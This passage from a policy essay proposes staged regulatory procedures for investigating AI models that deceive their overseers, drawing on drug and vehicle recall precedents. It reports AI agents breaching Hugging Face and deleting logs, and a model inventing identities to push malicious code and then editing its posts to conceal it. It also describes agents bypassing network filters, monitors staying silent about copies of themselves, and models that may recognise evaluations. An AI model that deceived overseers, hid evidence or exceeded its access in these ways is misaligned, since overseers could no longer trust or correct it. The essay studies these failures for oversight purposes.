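| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. But one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine agents independently deciding to break the rules would be. AISI could get a better estimate by repeating the exercise in a sealed simulation and, before each new run, removing everything the previous agent left.

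In some runs of the exercise, a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve the problem within the rules, which probably encouraged the agent to break them. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

In the most serious case, described earlier, Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. These edits resemble the altered log entries that investigators should examine from the first case, although the agent's target was an outsider. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions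 to do so.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that the person was real. It also could not say how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The investigation showed that the behaviour could arise and continue over several days, which gives some reason to suspect that Mythos 5 tends to act this way under those conditions. AISI planned an independent review by METR.

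### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives more detail about the company's search of its test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three cases of unauthorised access by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

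The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of any model's tendency to attack real systems, because in many of the runs the model may never have encountered one. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model reached a real system and could have chosen to stop.

In each incident, Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a configuration mistake. The models then treated real companies as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently as evidence to the contrary accumulated:

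- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model decided that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The misleading prompt supports that view, as does the lack of evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it, because correcting the false belief did not stop the attack. A company also has an interest in blaming a configuration mistake, which is easier to fix than a model's character. Even so, nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the models tried to deceive Anthropic, so it would be wrong to count these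 incidents as deception of overseers.

The incidents don't show that newer models behave better, even though the newest model was the one that stopped. Anthropic cautions that they were isolated and were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Running all three models several hundred times through simulated versions of all three scenarios would help separate the two. METR was due to receive the transcripts and permission to run the models, which would make this comparison possible.

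In late August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing its own incidents and AISI's in depth. In September, it acknowledged that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before a model's release was still difficult. The law firm Lowenstein argued that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report added another case, but all three organisations had been running hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a model doing office work would mislead its employer.

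### When the product conceals the evidence

Patients and doctors may fail to report a drug's side effects, but the drug has no influence over what they write. A deceptive model may be able to prevent reports by deleting a log entry, giving a reassuring explanation, or persuading a user that nothing went wrong, so the most deceptive models could generate the fewest reports.

The number of reported deceptions can fall even when a model deceives more often. If one version of a model misled its overseers 100 times a month and they noticed 20% of the deceptions, they would report 20 cases. If the next version misled them 300 times a month but they noticed only 5%, they would report 15.

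The nearest vehicle precedent is Volkswagen's diesel emissions software. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured the difference by fitting portable equipment to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and testing them under real driving conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had asked for the tests. On most routes the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed tests in a California state laboratory, so broken pollution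 controls were an unlikely explanation.

The researchers published their results in May 2014, but did not know why the cars behaved differently. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that the update had made little difference. When Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, it admitted that employees had used the update to help the cars recognise tests from the angle of the steering wheel.

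Volkswagen confessed to regulators in September 2015, after they refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In January 2017, the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

Two cars were enough to expose the problem because other cars of the same type ran the same software, and because the software could not control the measuring equipment. AI investigators also need records that the AI can't control. In the Hugging Face case, some agents deleted the activity logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a separate system. AISI likewise discovered its incident by monitoring network traffic rather than relying on the agents' reports.

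A regulator could also compare a model's behaviour in official evaluations and in ordinary use, as vehicle investigators compare results from the laboratory and the road. It could measure how often the model falsely reports a safety test during an evaluation, then check a random sample of similar reports from ordinary use against independent records. If the rates were 2 in 10,000 in the evaluation and 40 in 10,000 in ordinary use, the regulator would first need to check whether the ordinary tasks were harder. If they were not, it would have good reason to suspect that the model recognised the evaluation.

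The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker for explaining the result. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so investigators could look for the relevant code and emails about it. An AI developer may never have instructed its model to behave differently under test, and the model may be deceiving the developer too. Refusing to approve the next version could pressure a developer to investigate, but the developer could not disclose a cause it did not know.

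A second model may not reliably report the first one's misconduct either. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered warning a person about the others' misconduct. They found between three and six, and none of them gave a warning. Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so they should test whether a monitor reports misconduct by copies of itself as readily as misconduct by a different model.

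### Evidence about a model that has been replaced

Even a sound investigation may produce evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. METR published its account of Hugging Face 44 days after the period it covered, and the main model was already out of use. Most of the drug and vehicle investigations described earlier took far longer, but a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades and a car may be on the road for 15 years. AI developers often replace a model within months and may change its instructions or tools even more often.

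The developer can check whether an old result still applies by replaying the incident with both the old and new versions of the model. If the old version made 60 false claims in 1,000 replays and the new one made none, the new version's rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, less than a tenth of the old version's 6%. If running the old version would be dangerous, the developer could store it in a sealed environment and let outside investigators use it there.

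The new model may also pass a test because it recognises the scenario. Published accounts of an incident can end up in later models' training data, and the agents in the Hugging Face case had already used a published paper to guess how they would be scored. Investigators should therefore keep some scenarios private and change the details of others. If the new model is honest only in the scenario as it was reported in the news, retraining has probably not solved the problem.

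Replacing a model shouldn't automatically close the case either, because the same training may produce the deception again. Anthropic has said it is trying to fix or remove training exercises that reward misaligned behaviour. If investigators traced a deception to one of those exercises, they would need to check every other model trained on it. OpenAI's research model could also have influenced public models, for example by generating their training data, but METR's inquiry didn't cover that question either.

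## A staged trigger for AI deception, worked through

A regulator could combine the steps described so far into one procedure for AI systems that deceive their overseers. The version below is an illustration, with invented thresholds and time limits. Either a statistical signal or one credible case from a short list of grave events can start the procedure.

| Stage | What starts it | Who decides | Time limit |
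|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A report that identifies the product, the false statement, the person misled and the reporter | The regulator's case staff | 2 days |
| Signal by count | At least 10 cases, with the lower end of the reporting odds ratio's 95% interval above 1 among similar products | The regulator's analysts | Weekly check |
| Signal by grave event | One credible case of a listed event, such as an agent falsifying a disputed log entry | A duty officer | 24 hours |
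| Validation | Either kind of signal | Two reviewers who do not work for the developer | 7 days, or 2 for a grave event |
| Investigation | Cases that ordinary error and users' instructions do not explain | The head of investigations | 30 days, renewable once |
| Finding | The investigators' report | A panel that took no part in the investigation | 21 days, including 10 for the developer's reply |
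| Remedy check | The developer's correction | The investigators | 60 days |

The regulator's powers grow as the evidence improves:

| Stage | Powers | Interim measures | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Order the developer to keep the logs and the model version | None | The case enters the count, or staff ask for missing details |
| Signal | Ask how many tasks the model has handled | For a grave event only, remove the agent's write access to its own records | Validation |
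| Validation | Obtain the full log of each case | Require a second check on the kind of statement in dispute | Close with written reasons, keep under observation, or investigate |
| Investigation | Run the model, sample its logs at random, interview staff, and request data from other developers | Suspend the affected use for 30 days, with prompt review by a judge | Close, or send to the panel |
| Finding | Order a correction, restriction or withdrawal | Extend the suspension until the panel decides | No finding, or a finding that the developer can appeal |
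| Remedy check | Repeat the tests and sample ordinary use | Restore the restriction if the problem returns | Close, or reopen |

The panel would make a finding if the model more likely than not misleads its overseers in normal use in a way that creates an unreasonable risk. The panel would not have to show that the model intended to mislead. NHTSA has routinely missed its own time goals, so a regulator that missed one of these time limits would have to publish the reason.

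### From 30 cases to 10

Model A, the invented model from the earlier example, has 30 cases of suspected deception and a proportional reporting ratio of 3.0. Suppose the excess remains when analysts compare it only with other coding agents. Two reviewers then read the logs and sort the cases:

- Six are duplicates that the software missed.
- Ten are honest errors. In one, for example, a faulty test program reported a pass and the agent repeated it.
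- In four, the user had told the agent to make the false statement.
- In the other ten, the agent had seen that a safety test had failed or had not run, and told an engineer that it had passed.

Recalculating the ratio with only those ten cases would be a mistake, because nobody has checked the other models' 190 cases. The ten make up 1.0% of Model A's remaining 994 reports, the same share as the 190 out of 19,000, so the signal would seem to vanish. But if two-thirds of the 190 also turned out to be duplicates, errors or instructions, about 63 would remain, or 0.33%, and the ratio would again be about 3. The reviewers should either check a sample of the other models' cases in the same way or keep the original ratio.

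The grounds for excluding a case also need tight definitions. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a data breach. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell 13.1%. For AI, the exclusion "instructed by the user" should cover only a request for the specific false statement. If it also covered a general instruction to keep progress reports positive, a developer could put that instruction in every product and exclude nearly every case.

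The reviewers send the ten remaining cases for investigation. In the meantime, they require a person or a separate program to confirm every safety test that Model A reports as passed.

### 2,000 replays

The investigators restore each of the ten situations and run Model A from it 200 times. They do the same with a comparison model of similar ability.

| | Runs | Deceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
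| Model A | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Comparison model | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

If the deceptions are spread fairly evenly, Model A deceives about 24 times in each situation and the comparison model about 6 times, so Model A is worse in all ten situations. If each model were equally likely to be the worse one in each situation, Model A would be worse in all ten only about once in 1,000 investigations.

The fourfold gap still exaggerates the difference, because investigators chose the ten situations from Model A's own failures. A fairer test would add ten situations from reports about the comparison model. Suppose that in 2,000 runs of the added situations per model, Model A deceives in 180 (9%) and the comparison model in 100 (5%). Over all 4,000 runs per model, the rates are 10.5% and 4%, so Model A is about 2.6 times as likely to deceive. If Model A had done no worse than the comparison model in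 the added situations, the investigators would have had much less reason to blame something particular to Model A.

Neither 12% nor 10.5% is the rate at which Model A deceives people in ordinary use, because most tasks are very different from the situations that led to a report. Even in similar situations, replays may not match ordinary use, since the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

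### If two situations account for every deception

Now suppose that all 240 deceptions came from two of the original ten situations, with 120 in each. Model A deceives in 60% of runs in those two and in none of the 1,600 runs in the other eight. The average is still 12%, but Model A's rate is no longer near 12% in any situation. In this table, the comparison model's 60 deceptions are spread evenly in both versions.

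| | Spread evenly | Two situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's deceptions in each situation | About 24 of 200 | 120 of 200 in two, none in eight |
| Situations in which Model A is worse | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Rough 95% interval for Model A's average rate | 10% to 14% | 0% to 30% |
| Best description | A moderate tendency across these situations | A strong tendency under particular conditions |

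The interval is so wide in the second version because the sample is effectively ten situations, not 2,000 runs. Running one situation another thousand times would measure that situation's rate more precisely but reveal almost nothing about other situations. Treating all the runs as independent would give an interval of 11% to 13% in both versions.

In the second version, Model A is more honest than the comparison model in eight of the ten situations, so a finding that it is "generally deceptive" would be wrong. Closing the file because it behaved well in most situations would also be wrong, since Model A would mislead an engineer in either of the other two more often than not.

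The investigators therefore need to find out what the two situations have in common. Suppose both were overnight jobs in which the agent had failed a required safety test and could edit its own activity log. The investigators write 20 new situations with those features and run each 100 times. If Model A never deceives in them, something specific to the original two must be responsible, and the investigators have to keep looking. But suppose it deceives in 900 of the 2,000 runs (45%), and at least once in 18 of the 20 situations. When they repeat the runs with a read-only log, the number falls to 40 (2%). The investigators can now describe the conditions in which Model A tends to deceive, and making the log read-only is a likely remedy.

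The developer can then use its records to estimate how often this happens. If customers give Model A 4 million agent tasks a month and one in 2,000 has these features, about 900 of those 2,000 tasks would end in a false safety report at the 45% rate. Applying the 12% average to all 4 million tasks would give 480,000 false reports, which the evidence doesn't support.

### What the regulator would declare

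At each stage, the regulator should claim only what it has established:

| Point reached | What it would declare | What would have closed the file |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Reports of deception are unusually common for Model A | The excess disappears among similar products |
| Validation | Ten cases need investigation | All 30 have ordinary explanations |
| Replays | Model A made false reports in 12% of runs in ten recorded situations | No false reports in the replays or in a random sample of logs |
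| Finding, if spread evenly | Model A misleads its overseers about safety tests in a range of coding work | The panel decides that other safeguards reliably catch the false reports |
| Finding, if concentrated | Model A misleads its overseers about failed safety tests when it works overnight and can edit its log | The pattern does not recur in new situations |
| Remedy check | The correction has worked under the conditions tested | A successful check closes the file |

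Suppose the developer makes the log read-only, retrains the model, and gives it a new version number. In 2,000 further runs, the new version makes no false reports, so its rate under those conditions is probably below 0.15%. The regulator also compares two months of ordinary tasks with the test system's own records. It finds four false reports in 4,000 tasks with the same features, where the old version would have produced about 1,800. The regulator could then reasonably close the file. The finding about the old version would stand, and the regulator could reopen the file if new cases appeared.

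### One grave event

The other route starts with a single listed event, such as an agent adding a false entry to its log after an engineer questions it. Within 24 hours, the duty officer orders the developer to preserve the evidence and remove the agent's write access to its log. Two reviewers then have two days to rule out the innocent explanations.

Suppose they do, and the agent falsifies the log again in 3 of 1,000 replays, a rate of about 0.3% with an interval from 0.06% to 0.9%. The regulator could declare that the model had deceived an overseer and had done it again under test, but not yet that it does so "consistently", as the IDAIS red line requires. The log could stay read-only whether or not the panel makes a finding.

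### How published designs compare

Dai and colleagues' proposal for aggregated individual reporting is the closest to the statistical route. In one of their examples, OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT. If the reports show widespread dangerous behaviour, the company restores the previous model and examines why its internal tests missed the problem.

Whoever runs the mechanism also decides what happens next. Dai and colleagues compare a developer, a customer such as a hospital, and an outside body such as a government or charity. A developer has the best information and can fix the model directly, but it can also ignore the result. An outside body is more independent, but it usually sees only the reports and cannot change the system. The illustrated procedure is meant to combine these advantages by giving a regulator access to the developer's records.

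Dai and colleagues also show why aggregated reports have to lead to action. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Researchers have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. An AI regulator that simply forwarded every report to the developer could get thousands of replies without any investigation taking place.

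Wei and Heim offer a framework for designing a reporting system, not a procedure for reaching findings. Its seven dimensions are:

- the system's purpose;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- whether it includes near misses and hazards as well as harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who can learn the reporter's identity;
- what happens after a report.

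The illustrated procedure has a weakness under Wei and Heim's framework because it uses the same reports for learning and for holding developers accountable. They find such combined systems rare. US aviation separates the two purposes by letting pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The aviation regulator generally cannot use those reports to punish anyone. The programme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

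An AI version of the aviation programme could let engineers report near misses to a separate body, which would tell the regulator about patterns without naming the engineers. But it would need the industry's cooperation. When the US rail regulator copied the aviation programme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little information, would be more willing.

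The two designs also differ on who should receive reports first. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer, and 10% to a public authority. A regulator that waited for people to contact it directly would miss most reports about AI. Companies that build products on someone else's model should therefore have to pass on what their customers tell them.

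### Recall powers and investigation boards

Governments have started to create or propose parts of the later stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act lets authorities require a provider that has broken the rules to withdraw, recall or restrict an AI system or model. In some circumstances, they can also ask other companies to restrict the connections through which customers use the system or model. But the Act's explicit instruction to respond to serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, a category defined mainly by use. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act leaves any response to the Commission's discretion. Europe therefore has strong powers for the final stage but no rule about when a pattern of deception should lead to their use.

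In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. According to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. It would also give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would require independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments.

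A regulator could impose the interim measures described above only if the developer could carry them out, so the duty to keep a shutdown mechanism would be useful even if nobody ever needed the emergency power. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from an advocacy group, would allow emergency intervention when existing standards can't keep up with an imminent threat, subject to prompt judicial review. Judicial review matters more for a suspension than for a read-only log, because losing its main product for a month could seriously harm a developer even if the suspicion proved wrong.

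An investigation board would fill a different gap. On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. The board could recommend improvements but would have no enforcement power and could not assign legal liability.

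Those limits might make companies more willing to talk, but another agency would have to order any restriction. The board would also examine significant cyber incidents, and ten false safety reports from a coding agent might never qualify as one, even if they revealed a serious pattern.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena want a federal board with more power to obtain evidence. Modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, it could compel documents and testimony. It would open investigations "only upon clear triggers" and limit them to the incident. The first condition fits a staged procedure well, but the second could prevent investigators from asking whether the same model had deceived people elsewhere. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach also had to leave out that question.

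*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reporting of AI incidents that threaten national security, but only after a system has been deployed. A similar limit on the procedure illustrated here would exclude some of the best evidence, because developers watch their own tests much more closely than customers watch ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

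### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI imposed several interim measures on itself after the Hugging Face breach. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release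 of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

No regulator required OpenAI to take these steps. As in the vaccine pauses, the company acted before it fully understood the problem. The steps also show the main advantage of leaving the first response to the developer, which can stop a training run long before a regulator has read the report. However, OpenAI paused because of security failures and unauthorised actions, not in response to proven deception.

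Their weakness is that OpenAI also decided what to pause and when to resume. It said it would restart training after the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders cannot check. Under the illustrated procedure, the developer could still pause at once, but it would have to record the evidence, the models affected and a testable condition for resuming, such as no escapes in a stated number of simulated runs. That record would also protect the developer if it resumed early and something went wrong, because it could show that it had met its own condition.

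### One clear deception should be enough

Many people would object to waiting for a pattern at all. If an employee knowingly forged one safety certificate, an employer would not wait for more forgeries before concluding that the employee was dishonest.

Under the procedure, one grave case is enough to open an investigation and restrict the system, but a general finding requires more, because one episode doesn't show how often the model will deceive or under what conditions. An employer can judge a forger partly by what the forger must have known and wanted, but investigators can't yet establish a model's motives as confidently. If they withdrew a model after one episode, its replacement might be one that deceived more often but had not been caught.

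That reply fails when one success could do irreversible damage. If a model hides the fact that it has copied itself outside its developer's control, it shouldn't matter whether it does so in 1% of runs or 10%. The panel should be able to find a model dangerous from one well-documented case of deception about escape or about help with weapons of mass destruction. The drafter would have to keep this exception narrow, or people would soon argue that every case qualifies.

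### Stages may be too slow

The finding on Model A could come 58 days after the signal, even if everyone met every deadline. An agent can do a great deal of harm within hours, and the developer might have released another version before the finding is made.

Interim measures answer much of this objection because they can be taken before the finding. A faster finding also wouldn't make detection any earlier. AISI stopped its hacking exercise within an hour of the alert in July, but the agents had already been misbehaving for three days, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster panel.

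A regulator that needs 24 hours to act cannot stop a three-hour attack. Safety then depends on automatic limits that the developer has already built, and investigators can only use the staged procedure afterwards to examine why those limits failed. The procedure is even weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall those copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

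### Developers control the evidence

The members of Congress who have examined the Hugging Face inquiry object to how little outsiders saw. Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, criticised OpenAI in a letter to the company for giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access. According to CyberScoop, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also complained about how little the outside investigators could see and asked the company for detailed internal communications.

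A regulator could reduce this problem by ordering that logs be preserved as soon as a case arrives and choosing its own random sample of them. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to identify which agent took an action, which would help investigators connect logs held by different companies. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the EU's AI Act has the company using it notify the provider before the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes notifying both at the same time, so that the provider has no head start.

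The regulator could also treat missing records as evidence against the developer. If the developer deleted the logs of 40 disputed tasks after a preservation order, the panel could assume that the deleted logs supported the complaints.

This works only when the regulator knows the records existed. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they fear others will use the documents against them. A law could require minimum logs, but a developer would still know far more than the regulator about which unrecorded details mattered. An innocent developer might also lack records because another law required it to delete customers' private data. Treating that gap as guilt would be unfair, but a regulator that ignored every such gap would reward developers who found lawful reasons to delete records.

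### Counting may punish honest reporters

Suppose two developers' models each deceive their overseers 1,000 times in a million tasks. One developer monitors carefully and reports 300 cases, while the other reports 30. A regulator that relied on report counts would investigate the more honest developer.

Dai and colleagues' test for incoming reports allows for such differences if the analyst can put a limit on them. Here the first model has ten times as many reports per task, but its developer may also be ten times as thorough, so the excess doesn't show that the model deceives more often. The regulator could check by drawing 10,000 tasks at random from each company. It would expect to find about ten deceptions in each sample, which would show that the models deceive at similar rates and that the second developer had missed or withheld most of its cases.

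The safe harbours that GovAI proposes would also help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

Neither measure protects a developer from publicity. Customers who read that a model is under investigation may switch to a competitor before any audit shows the competitor is just as bad. The regulator could keep early signals confidential, but then customers would not know to check their own logs. The regulator would probably have to publish the competitors' audit results with the signal, which would be fairer but slower.

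### Other countries may not accept the finding

Governments already respond differently to the same incident. California decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold, while the European Commission opened an inquiry. If one country declared that a model from a rival country's leading company had deceived its overseers, the rival might suspect that the declaration was part of a trade dispute.

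Countries are more likely to accept evidence that they can test for themselves. The first regulator could share the exact model version, the recorded situations and the rules for scoring a deception, and let the second repeat the 2,000 runs. Even if both got 12%, they might choose different restrictions. Similarly, European and American regulators broadly agreed on the evidence about semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, but for a time had different warnings on the labels.

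Governments could cooperate in some ways without shared findings. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October proposes a secure channel to China, like the Cold War's red phone, for incidents that threaten either country, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A government could use the channel to warn of an escaped agent without first persuading the other side that deception was involved.

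Repeating the tests is hardest when the parties most distrust each other. A government that regards a model as a military asset is unlikely to let a rival's experts run it, and someone could learn how to defeat a safeguard even from the recorded situations. The two governments could ask a neutral laboratory to run the tests, but they would have to trust the laboratory with the model and believe that nobody had substituted a more honest version.
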